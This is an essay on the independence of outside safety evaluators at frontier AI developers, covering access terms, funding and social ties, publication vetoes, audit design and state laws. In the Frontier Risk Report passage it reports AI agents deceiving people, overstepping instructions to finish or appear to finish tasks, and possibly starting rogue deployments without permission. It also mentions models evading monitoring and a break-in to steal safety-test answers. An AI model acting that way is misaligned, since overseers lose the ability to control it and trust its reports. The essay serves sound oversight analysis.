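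| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is provisionally agreed |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, then a public report |

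Each assessment is narrow, but within its scope an assessor can check things that no outsider could check from published documents. For example, one claim Apollo Research will examine is that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. A finished model may show few signs of such an incentive, but the training data and saved versions of the model might reveal it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the assessor's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement.

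The strictest limits are on contact with staff. OpenAI has approved certain employees to talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

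Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that somebody switched off the monitoring for a weekend. The confirmation rule makes some sense here, because the engineer might be mistaken, and Apollo could check the logs or ask OpenAI. If confirmation is refused, Apollo can publicise that. The rule on approved contacts is harder to defend. An engineer who isn't on the list would have to accept that the company will hear about the conversation before it properly starts. Many would say nothing, and Apollo couldn't report what they would have told it.

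NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who thought only two of the four organisations could really talk to employees. Von Arx said interviews help assessors find their blind spots, but objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack: "Imagine being an 'employee'" without it. Transluce agrees that the promised level of access hasn't been provided, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own access as "not comparable to" that of an employee.

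OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims. That is a reasonable defence of the pilot, and a six-week project may not need access to everything an employee can see. But Altman had promised "employee-like" access, and OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know what that meant.

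Transluce's terms with OpenAI let an outsider see a lot that it can't make public. Its staff will use at least one model that OpenAI runs only internally, read the model's unedited reasoning, and examine a large number of records from earlier training and tests. But they can't publish any results about internal-only models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee. So the committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will learn if the internal model behaves badly, but the public may not find out until a related model is released.

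### Anthropic's embedded programme

Anthropic's version sounds broader. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Accenture's work will include alignment assessments and attacks on the models' safeguards. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

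Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore says evaluators should examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose much the same arrangement. Like OpenAI, Anthropic says nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

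The two programmes are hard to rank by depth. Anthropic promised METR's team broader access, and the team's autumn assessment drew on data about the whole research process, which suits checking claims about how the company works. But METR didn't try the unreleased models for that assessment. At OpenAI, METR will be confined to one training run, but it will be able to question the model at different stages of that run and search for failures the company missed. That arrangement suits checking claims about what a particular model learned to do.

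Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. If METR did the same at both companies, readers could compare the companies' "employee-like access" by the requests each one turned down.

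## Can reviewers who depend on access stay independent?

METR was able to study Anthropic's research records in autumn 2026 because Anthropic gave it access, which Anthropic could refuse next time. Any outsider who wants to see more than the public documents depends on a developer in this way. METR has still published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so honest review is possible despite this dependence. But METR admits that its need for good relations with developers has affected its work, partly by leading it to leave things out.

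A developer can influence a reviewer by paying for the work, controlling what the reviewer publishes, or ending the reviewer's access. Friendships between the two staffs can also influence the reviewer. Any of these can bias a review even if nobody lies.

Payment matters partly because whoever pays usually chooses. Suppose five honest firms would examine the same evidence and estimate the chance of a serious failure. Their estimates vary around an average of 10%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A developer that picked a firm at random should expect to hear 10%. If it has read the firms' earlier work and can tell which is the most lenient, it should expect the lowest of five estimates. For normally distributed estimates, that is

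$$10\% - 1.16 \times 2\% \approx 7.7\%$$

A developer that picks its own reviewer gets a more reassuring answer, even when the reviewer reports exactly what it believes. This is true even if a charity pays for the review.

Control over publication has a similar effect on finished reviews. If 20 of every 100 honest reviews are unfavourable and developers block half of those, 10 of the 90 published reviews will be unfavourable. The unfavourable share falls from 20% to 11%, even though every published review is honest.

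A developer's power to end access mostly influences a reviewer's close calls. A reviewer who hopes to return has to decide whether a doubtful criticism is worth an argument, and dropping any one of them may be reasonable. But if the reviewer decides every close call in the developer's favor, the review will be more favorable than the evidence supports. Friendship with the developer's staff can bias a review in the same way, even without a threat to access. A reviewer who knows that the engineer behind a test is careful will probably ask fewer questions about it, and so may miss the engineer's mistakes.

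### What evaluators disclose about money

METR is unusually well protected against financial influence. It runs mainly on donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. This last rule matters because Anthropic's staff may soon give large sums to AI safety groups. The rule is harder to apply when an employee gives to a pooled fund, because the fund decides where the money goes, and METR's supporters include pooled funds.

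METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. With that much money from other sources, it can afford to turn down a developer's fee.

METR does accept a significant amount of free model use from developers, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. If developers stopped providing this, METR could presumably pay for much of its work on public models. But it couldn't buy access to a model that a developer had decided not to show anyone, so donations solve the problem of payment but not of access.

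Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of Anthropic's own evaluators, fits this standard awkwardly. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic in any ordinary sense, but it benefits when its clients trust Claude.

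Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has a different kind of tie to the lab. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer is a fairly strong sign of independence, but Goodfire's owners might still sell one day, so they have a reason to care what a potential buyer thinks of the company. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

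Apollo Research has published more about its control over the text than about payment. A reader of its summary of the disclosure terms for its OpenAI pilot can't tell whether OpenAI pays for the work, or how much. Payment wouldn't discredit the work, since many competent auditors charge the companies they audit. But the size of the payment matters, because a $200,000 fee that would be negligible to Accenture might keep a small non-profit open for months.

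Each published assessment could address this in a sentence or two by stating how much the developer gave the evaluator in cash and free computing, and what share of the evaluator's yearly income that was. Evaluators who take nothing could say so there.

### Friends and shared offices

Reviewers can refuse AI companies' money more easily than they can avoid socialising with the companies' employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the question "No." An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under similar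 rules. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Gyges is right about authority. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

Gyges goes further and writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That claim is much less convincing, because METR had publicly faulted Anthropic's case on automated research four months earlier and challenged the company's account again in November. A developer that wanted a docile reviewer could have chosen one less likely to criticize it. Still, these disagreements can't rule out a milder bias, because readers can't see any criticisms METR chose not to make.

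In such a small field, a strict recusal rule that barred anyone with friends at the developer would exclude many of the people who know what to look for. People often learn how frontier models work by working at a frontier developer, as Benton did before moving from Anthropic's safety team to METR. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. For the most contested judgements, it could also give the final say to a colleague with no close ties to the developer, even if others did most of the investigation.

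### METR's terms since the spring

METR used to have little formal protection. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but it didn't yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought evaluators needed. Its contracts have since become more detailed, and they have varied in how much control they give the developer over publication.

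| Published in 2026 | Subject | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March and 8 May | Two of Anthropic's risk arguments | Redact the review or veto it |
| 19 May | Frontier Risk Report on four developers | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving any of it, but not veto the report |
| 20 October | Anthropic's argument on misalignment | Redact any part of the review or veto it |
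| 5 November | Anthropic's argument on automated research | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

The order of publication is misleading because it makes the return of the veto in October look like a step backwards. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that their engagement began before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators on 15 October, and that they expected different terms in future. The May reviews are a similar case. METR published one that Anthropic could have vetoed and, eleven days later, one that no company could veto.

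METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. It cites its approach to transparency as the basis for the right it had in November to disclose redactions. This right is an improvement on a developer veto, under which the public may never learn that a review existed. When a reviewer can disclose redactions, readers at least know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. They may still be unable to check the argument, as the heavy redactions in November showed.

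Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is useful but will be hard to enforce, because evidence of a failure inside a company is nearly always confidential. Apollo can, however, explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

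None of these publication terms requires a developer to invite the reviewer back. A reviewer is in a stronger position if it has evidence no developer can take away. In its March review, METR (2026) used its own time-horizon estimates for various Claude models, which it hadn't collected for that review. If Anthropic had ended the engagement, METR would have lost the private material but kept those estimates.

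### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report gives the clearest account of how dependence affects a reviewer. The report is a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

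Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. The company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which also drew on its own tests and public sources.

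METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but didn't have the means to make one very hard to stop. On difficult tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. According to METR, the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

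No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This gave METR more editorial independence than it had in earlier engagements.

But each company could leave the pilot without explanation at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have left to stay out of the public one. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company took part and left. Like a veto, this right to leave could make the industry look better than it is, since a company with bad results has more reason to use it.

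METR acknowledges the less formal effects. Its need for good working relationships with companies influenced its decision to offer the silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, so some interesting details that supported its main claims were left out. It sometimes withheld an unflattering claim, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

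METR nonetheless stands by its conclusions, and its account offers some good reasons to believe them. It says the unflattering claims it left out were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. The participants also presumably didn't welcome the main finding, that their own agents might be able to start running without permission. And because METR was describing the risk at the time across the four companies, it could answer the question without saying which company was the worst.

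These reasons defend the main conclusion better than the rest. Ten embarrassing details about a company might each be irrelevant to whether a rogue deployment could survive, yet together show that the company was careless. Someone choosing an employer or a supplier would want the comparison between companies that METR avoided. METR also decided for itself which omissions mattered, and describes its decisions about noting redactions as subjective. A second reader from outside METR with access to the private reports could check those decisions without publishing anything confidential.

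One commenter on METR's summary of the report thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but it is less clear now because Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to embed evaluators and six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. They have few credible organisations to choose from, and a developer that lost METR would have to explain why. METR could therefore refuse to let developers withdraw silently when it repeats the exercise, which it tentatively plans to do in late 2026.

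Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a more basic argument against relying on evaluators' judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science is ready. Developers rarely make standard claims about losing control of AI that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant's friendships matter less when the accounting rules are clear and another accountant can repeat the sums. AI safety reviews have fewer rules and less public evidence, so readers have to rely more on the reviewer's character. Publishing more evidence would therefore also make a reviewer's dependence less harmful.

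### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from factory audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have environmental audits, and plants normally choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

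The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the new rules:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, so no auditor relied on a plant for payment.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

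The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

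Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks together.

There is little reason to expect an 80% improvement from doing the same with AI evaluators. Gujarat's auditors were writing down false numbers, and there is no comparable evidence that METR or Apollo does so. METR admits to leaving out marginal criticisms and comparisons, which is a much smaller fault but also harder to detect. A second team can't measure whether a catastrophic risk is "low" the way it can remeasure the soot from a chimney.

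### What a field with few reviewers could copy

The common pool would be the easiest part to copy, because it works even with only three or four evaluators. Developers would pay into a fund according to their size, and people with no stake in any of them would set the fees and pay the evaluators. METR's donors already do something similar for METR. A pool would most help organisations that can't raise $71 million, and it would let new evaluators enter the field without first winning a developer's business.

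Random assignment is much harder. Apollo specialises in AI scheming and SecureBio in biology, so a lottery between them would often send the wrong experts. Developers would also have to trust every evaluator in the draw with their most sensitive information. A lottery could work within a single organisation, though. If METR had five people qualified to review an argument, it could exclude anyone with close ties to the developer and draw the lead reviewer from the rest. Even without a lottery, the body that ran the pool could choose the evaluator, which would stop the developer from picking a lenient one.

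Repeat checks look more promising, because a second evaluator needn't redo the whole review. Suppose a review covers 20 claims and the reviewer has been too lenient on four of them. If another organisation rechecks five claims at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the four is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{16}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} \approx 72\%$$

With a quarter of the work, the second evaluator would have nearly a three-in-four chance of examining a lenient verdict. The chance of catching one would be somewhat lower, because the evaluator might not recognise every one it examined. But the first reviewer wouldn't know in advance which claims the second would choose, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them. The checks would work best on factual matters, such as whether a survey respondent gave the answer the developer reported. Two honest experts might disagree on matters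 of judgement, and it would be useful for the public to know that they did.

The second evaluator would need to see the same private evidence, so the developer would have to agree at the start to share it. The developer should also have to keep that evidence unchanged until the check was over.

The Gujarat audits are a less useful guide to limiting a developer's power to end access, because the plants were legally required to undergo them. A voluntary contract could at least discourage a developer from ending access. It might last two years instead of covering a single review, and allow the evaluator to announce that the developer had ended it early.

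Developers need to be able to cut off access in an emergency. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If an evaluator holding a developer's training records suffered a worse breach, the developer would be right to suspend access that day. The contract could allow this but require the developer to give its reason, and let the evaluator publish the date of the suspension and the questions it was still investigating. A developer could still use security as an excuse to remove a reviewer who had found something embarrassing, but outsiders could see what the reviewer had been working on.

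## Do public pressure and law strengthen or weaken technical review?

A good contract can discourage a developer from cutting off a reviewer's access, but the developer must first agree to grant it. Campaigners may unintentionally influence that decision. Some people think public attacks make developers refuse outside review, because anything a reviewer finds could be used in the next attack. Others think attacks make developers more willing to work with moderate reviewers, because a company facing public criticism wants someone credible to examine its work and would rather deal with METR than with PauseAI.

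Each view could be right about some developers. Suppose another public attack would cost a developer *h*, and letting a reviewer in would cost *c* in staff time and leaked secrets. The chance of an attack is *p*₀ if the developer keeps the reviewer out and *p*₁ if it doesn't. If the developer cares only about these costs, it should let the reviewer in when

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,h > c$$

If the reviewer's presence cuts the chance of an attack by critics from 50% to 30%, and *c* is $2 million, access pays once an attack would cost the developer more than $10 million. Fiercer campaigning then helps the reviewer. But if the developer expects the reviewer's findings to raise the chance to 60%, access never pays, and fiercer campaigning gives the developer more reason for secrecy. So the disagreement is largely about whether having a reviewer inside the company makes attacks by critics more likely.

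### Boycotts, partnerships and protests

Working with one environmental group seems to reduce a firm's conflict with others. Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, studied 136 environmental groups and 600 firms and found that when a firm collaborated with one group, it also faced fewer lawsuits, protests and similar attacks from others.

Attacks can also make a company more open in the long run. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) tracked 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009, counting the boycotts and shareholder proposals they faced on social issues. Companies that faced more were more likely to start publishing a social responsibility report or to set up a board committee on social responsibility. The researchers then matched 121 cases where a company took one of these steps with similar companies that hadn't. The companies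 that took the step became more receptive to later challenges than the others, and the difference was still there up to four years later.

"Receptive" has a narrow meaning here. A company can agree to a shareholder proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to leave it off the ballot. If a company receives *V* proposals, agrees to *P* and fights *N*, and *P* is larger than *N*, its score is

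$$\frac{P^2 - PN}{V^2}$$

A company that agrees to three of four proposals and fights the fourth scores 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers could score AI developers in much the same way, based on how they respond to evaluators' requests for access, if more evaluators published those requests, as Transluce has promised to do.

The more receptive companies didn't show a matching rise in their social responsibility ratings, so we can't tell whether their behavior improved.

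Attacks can also scare off the partners a company wants. Odziemkowska (2022) found in *Frenemies* that firms often looked for partners after an attack, just when environmental groups were most reluctant to work with a company their allies opposed. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe?*, the data covered more than 1,800 clashes and 357 partnerships. Moderate groups formed partnerships more often than radical ones, and moderates with strong ties to radicals did so more often still. Groups that specialised in collaboration suffered less backlash, because nobody expected them to protest. METR and Apollo Research also specialise in collaboration, so they probably risk less backlash than a campaign group would. Still, after the BP oil spill in 2010, donations fell by more than half at environmental groups that had worked with oil and gas firms.

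Pressure and partnership may also affect firms differently. Odziemkowska and Zhu argue in *Friend or Foe* that both affect how firms innovate, but that attacks increase the amount of innovation more because the threat of damage encourages risk-taking.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on how the public reacts when a movement has a radical wing. The 2,772 participants each read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had a radical aim, and whether it marched peacefully or used tactics such as damaging property.

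Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate one from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment. The scales differ, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the results comparable:

$$\frac{5.25 - 5.01}{1.70} \approx \frac{73.15 - 69.31}{27.8} \approx 0.14$$

This is a small effect. If we picked at random one person who had read about radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would support the moderate group more than the second would about 54% of the time, assuming the answers follow a normal curve.

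A radical aim didn't raise support for the moderate group in either experiment. PauseAI and ControlAI have a radical aim by the industry's standards, but they mostly pursue it through protest and lobbying. On these results, their demand for a halt wouldn't make METR look more reasonable to the public. Radical tactics might, but they also reduced support for the group that used them. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found in three experiments that such tactics hurt the cause as well, whereas Simpson and colleagues found that they didn't. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, later reported two experiments, with 485 and 455 participants, and the moderates gained support in only one.

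None of these experiments involved a company deciding whom to let in. The corporate studies did, but a restaurant chain that works with an environmental group to reduce waste risks much less than a developer that opens its training records. The *c* in the inequality above is therefore far higher for frontier developers, so they may need much more pressure before they let outsiders in, or may never do so voluntarily.

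### After the Hugging Face break-in

Developers' behavior in autumn 2026 suggests that public attacks do not generally make them less open to outside review. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), described an intrusion of more than 17,000 actions that was meant to steal the answers to a safety test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition saw the incident as a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly. Within weeks, both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised outsiders deeper access.

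OpenAI kept its models open to outside testers even after a failure at a testing firm. In August, it disclosed that a mistake in a test environment at Irregular, a security testing firm, had let models reach the public internet. OpenAI said it was strengthening such environments so that independent labs could continue their work.

So public attacks don't always lead developers to restrict outside reviewers' access. It is much harder to show that the attacks led to the access described here, partly because outside review had been proposed before the public alarm. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* already said that frontier developers should engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of their evaluations and risk reports. The same month, METR (2026) wrote in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that an ordinary test before release couldn't establish whether models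 were simply getting better at evading monitoring. Establishing that would take deep access to internal systems.

In an essay that June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also gave a different reason for wanting stronger policy. He wrote that recent evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", and pointed to what Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that by 12 September Amodei was offering evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. The offer went further than the June proposal, and Anthropic could carry it out without waiting for a law.

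The break-in might explain both the criticism and the developers' promises. It gave critics something to object to and gave developers evidence that their own checks had missed something, so developers might have invited outsiders in even if they had ignored the critics. OpenAI also had a rival's pledge to match, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and new laws were approaching.

Cases of public pressure without an incident would better test whether criticism alone influences developers. The 2025 letter from 60 parliamentarians to Google comes close, and Google's next framework didn't include what they had asked for. This is only one case, but it suggests that incidents may influence developers more than criticism does. A serious incident that critics never heard about would be just as informative, but outsiders can't study one.

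Amodei's offer would still let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

### What the laws require

Developers can drop a voluntary commitment more easily than a legal requirement. California's SB 53 applies to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that they must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and can't make misleading statements about whether they follow it. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check the companies'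 claims.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

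In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what counts as appropriate in practice. A developer might think two weeks with a nearly finished model is enough, while an evaluator might want several months and access to training records.

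| Rule | Does it provide for outside review? | What changes for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, since January 2026 | No | A broken framework becomes a legal matter, and whistleblowers have protection |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | No | Developers must report serious incidents within days |
| SB 315, Illinois, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | A developer can't simply do without an auditor |
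| EU code of practice | Yes, with "appropriate" access | An evaluator has a basis for asking for more, but no definition to rely on |

Only Illinois clearly requires large developers to have an audit. A yearly audit may still be too infrequent. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, each audit would have to cover what used to be two years of progress.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, or to promise it vaguely, because they can face fines for breaking their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and didn't make clear who decides. The deadlines may have made the frameworks longer without making the commitments firmer.

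### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group based its allegation on a close reading of OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before deploying it.

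OpenAI replied that this was a misreading, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, it had said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously over long periods. The two readings are:

- The Midas Project: high cyber risk → special safeguards.
- OpenAI: high cyber risk *and* long-range autonomy → special safeguards.

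On the first reading, OpenAI broke its framework if the safeguards were missing. On the second, it did so only if the model also had long-range autonomy. A better test could show whether the model had that autonomy, but not which reading was right.

OpenAI's reading may well be what it originally meant. But it explained that meaning in the report for a model whose release depended on that reading, and a developer that can clarify its rules on release day isn't really bound by them. OpenAI could avoid a similar dispute by publishing clarifications before it tests a model. No ruling or fine appears to have followed the complaint, so the correct reading is still unsettled.

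Even without a ruling, the complaint probably drew more of a response from OpenAI than a blog post would have. The company had to defend its reading of the text in public, and it conceded that the text was unclear. Legal agreements can help outsiders in the same way. Not For Private Gain (2026) has been checking OpenAI against the agreements behind its corporate restructuring, which require annual public reports on progress toward its mission. It found early warning signs that OpenAI's nonprofit wasn't overseeing the company as intended under the agreements, but much of the evidence it needed wasn't public.

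### An auditor by 31 December

The White House Accord relies on promises from the six companies that signed it in September. They agreed to a four-point plan that includes independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as sticking with self-regulation.

In December the signatories each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed on a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that, by the January deadline, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

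Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dates also leave open who counts as a qualified auditor, what the auditor may see, whether the findings will be public, and what a company must do about a bad finding. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has never tested a frontier model.

The schedule is also tight. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month before the board committee is supposed to meet. METR needed ten weeks for its first full review and eleven for its autumn assessment at Anthropic. In January, the boards can check that their companies have hired an auditor, but most probably won't have findings to discuss.

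The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law in June. It argued that the proposal listed obligations such as third-party audits without spelling out the earlier steps they depended on. The Accord has the same problem. Auditors can't judge whether a company meets a standard that hasn't been written, and the companies' own minimum standards are due a month after they hire their auditors.

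### Ninety days to answer

The Belfer Center study calls for formal follow-up, based on a comparison with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. American air safety shows how such a system can work.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but, like METR, can't order anyone to make changes. But under section 1135 of title 49 of the US Code, the transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board makes to the Department of Transportation. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and give a timetable for what it adopts and reasons for what it refuses. The board publicly records whether it finds the response acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the department, can require a repair and send inspectors to check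 it.

If Anthropic had been under the same duty when METR published its review of the staff survey on 8 May 2026, it would have had to say by 6 August whether it would offer respondents an answer lower than "<50% chance", and if not, why not. That deadline would have fallen eight days before Anthropic published its next risk report. Complying with such a rule would take a developer very little effort, and readers wouldn't have to infer from the next report whether it had accepted the advice.

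Law could weaken technical review by making companies less candid. METR learns a lot because Anthropic's staff answer awkward questions, even when the answers reveal mistakes. If those answers could later support a fine or a lawsuit, the company might send every question through its lawyers. Air safety law also addresses this problem, by barring the use of the safety board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways, but companies have less reason to fear the investigation.

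A few people want something similar for AI. Leicht argued in September that the US government should be able to send investigators into a lab after an incident and get a report on what happened and what should change. He also wants a third-party organisation to keep a few people inside each lab permanently, reading its Slack and logs. The comparison with aviation is limited, because a crash leaves wreckage that everyone agrees is evidence of failure, while reviewers of AI mostly assess the risk of disasters that haven't happened.

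### Audits that protect the company

Compulsory audits could make matters worse if they replace other forms of accountability. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system might protect AI companies more than it protects people. It points to a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

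The worry is greatest when passing an audit protects a company from lawsuits. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed such a scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opt in, and certification would protect those developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models.

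In an invented example, a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage through misuse, so the developer's expected liability is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance would save the developer $50 million a year. If the safeguard costs $30 million a year, the developer should buy it. But if the law protects the developer from paying damages, the safeguard saves it nothing in damages, and it may buy the safeguard only if the certifier insists. The certifier then has to think of every safeguard that the threat of lawsuits would have encouraged.

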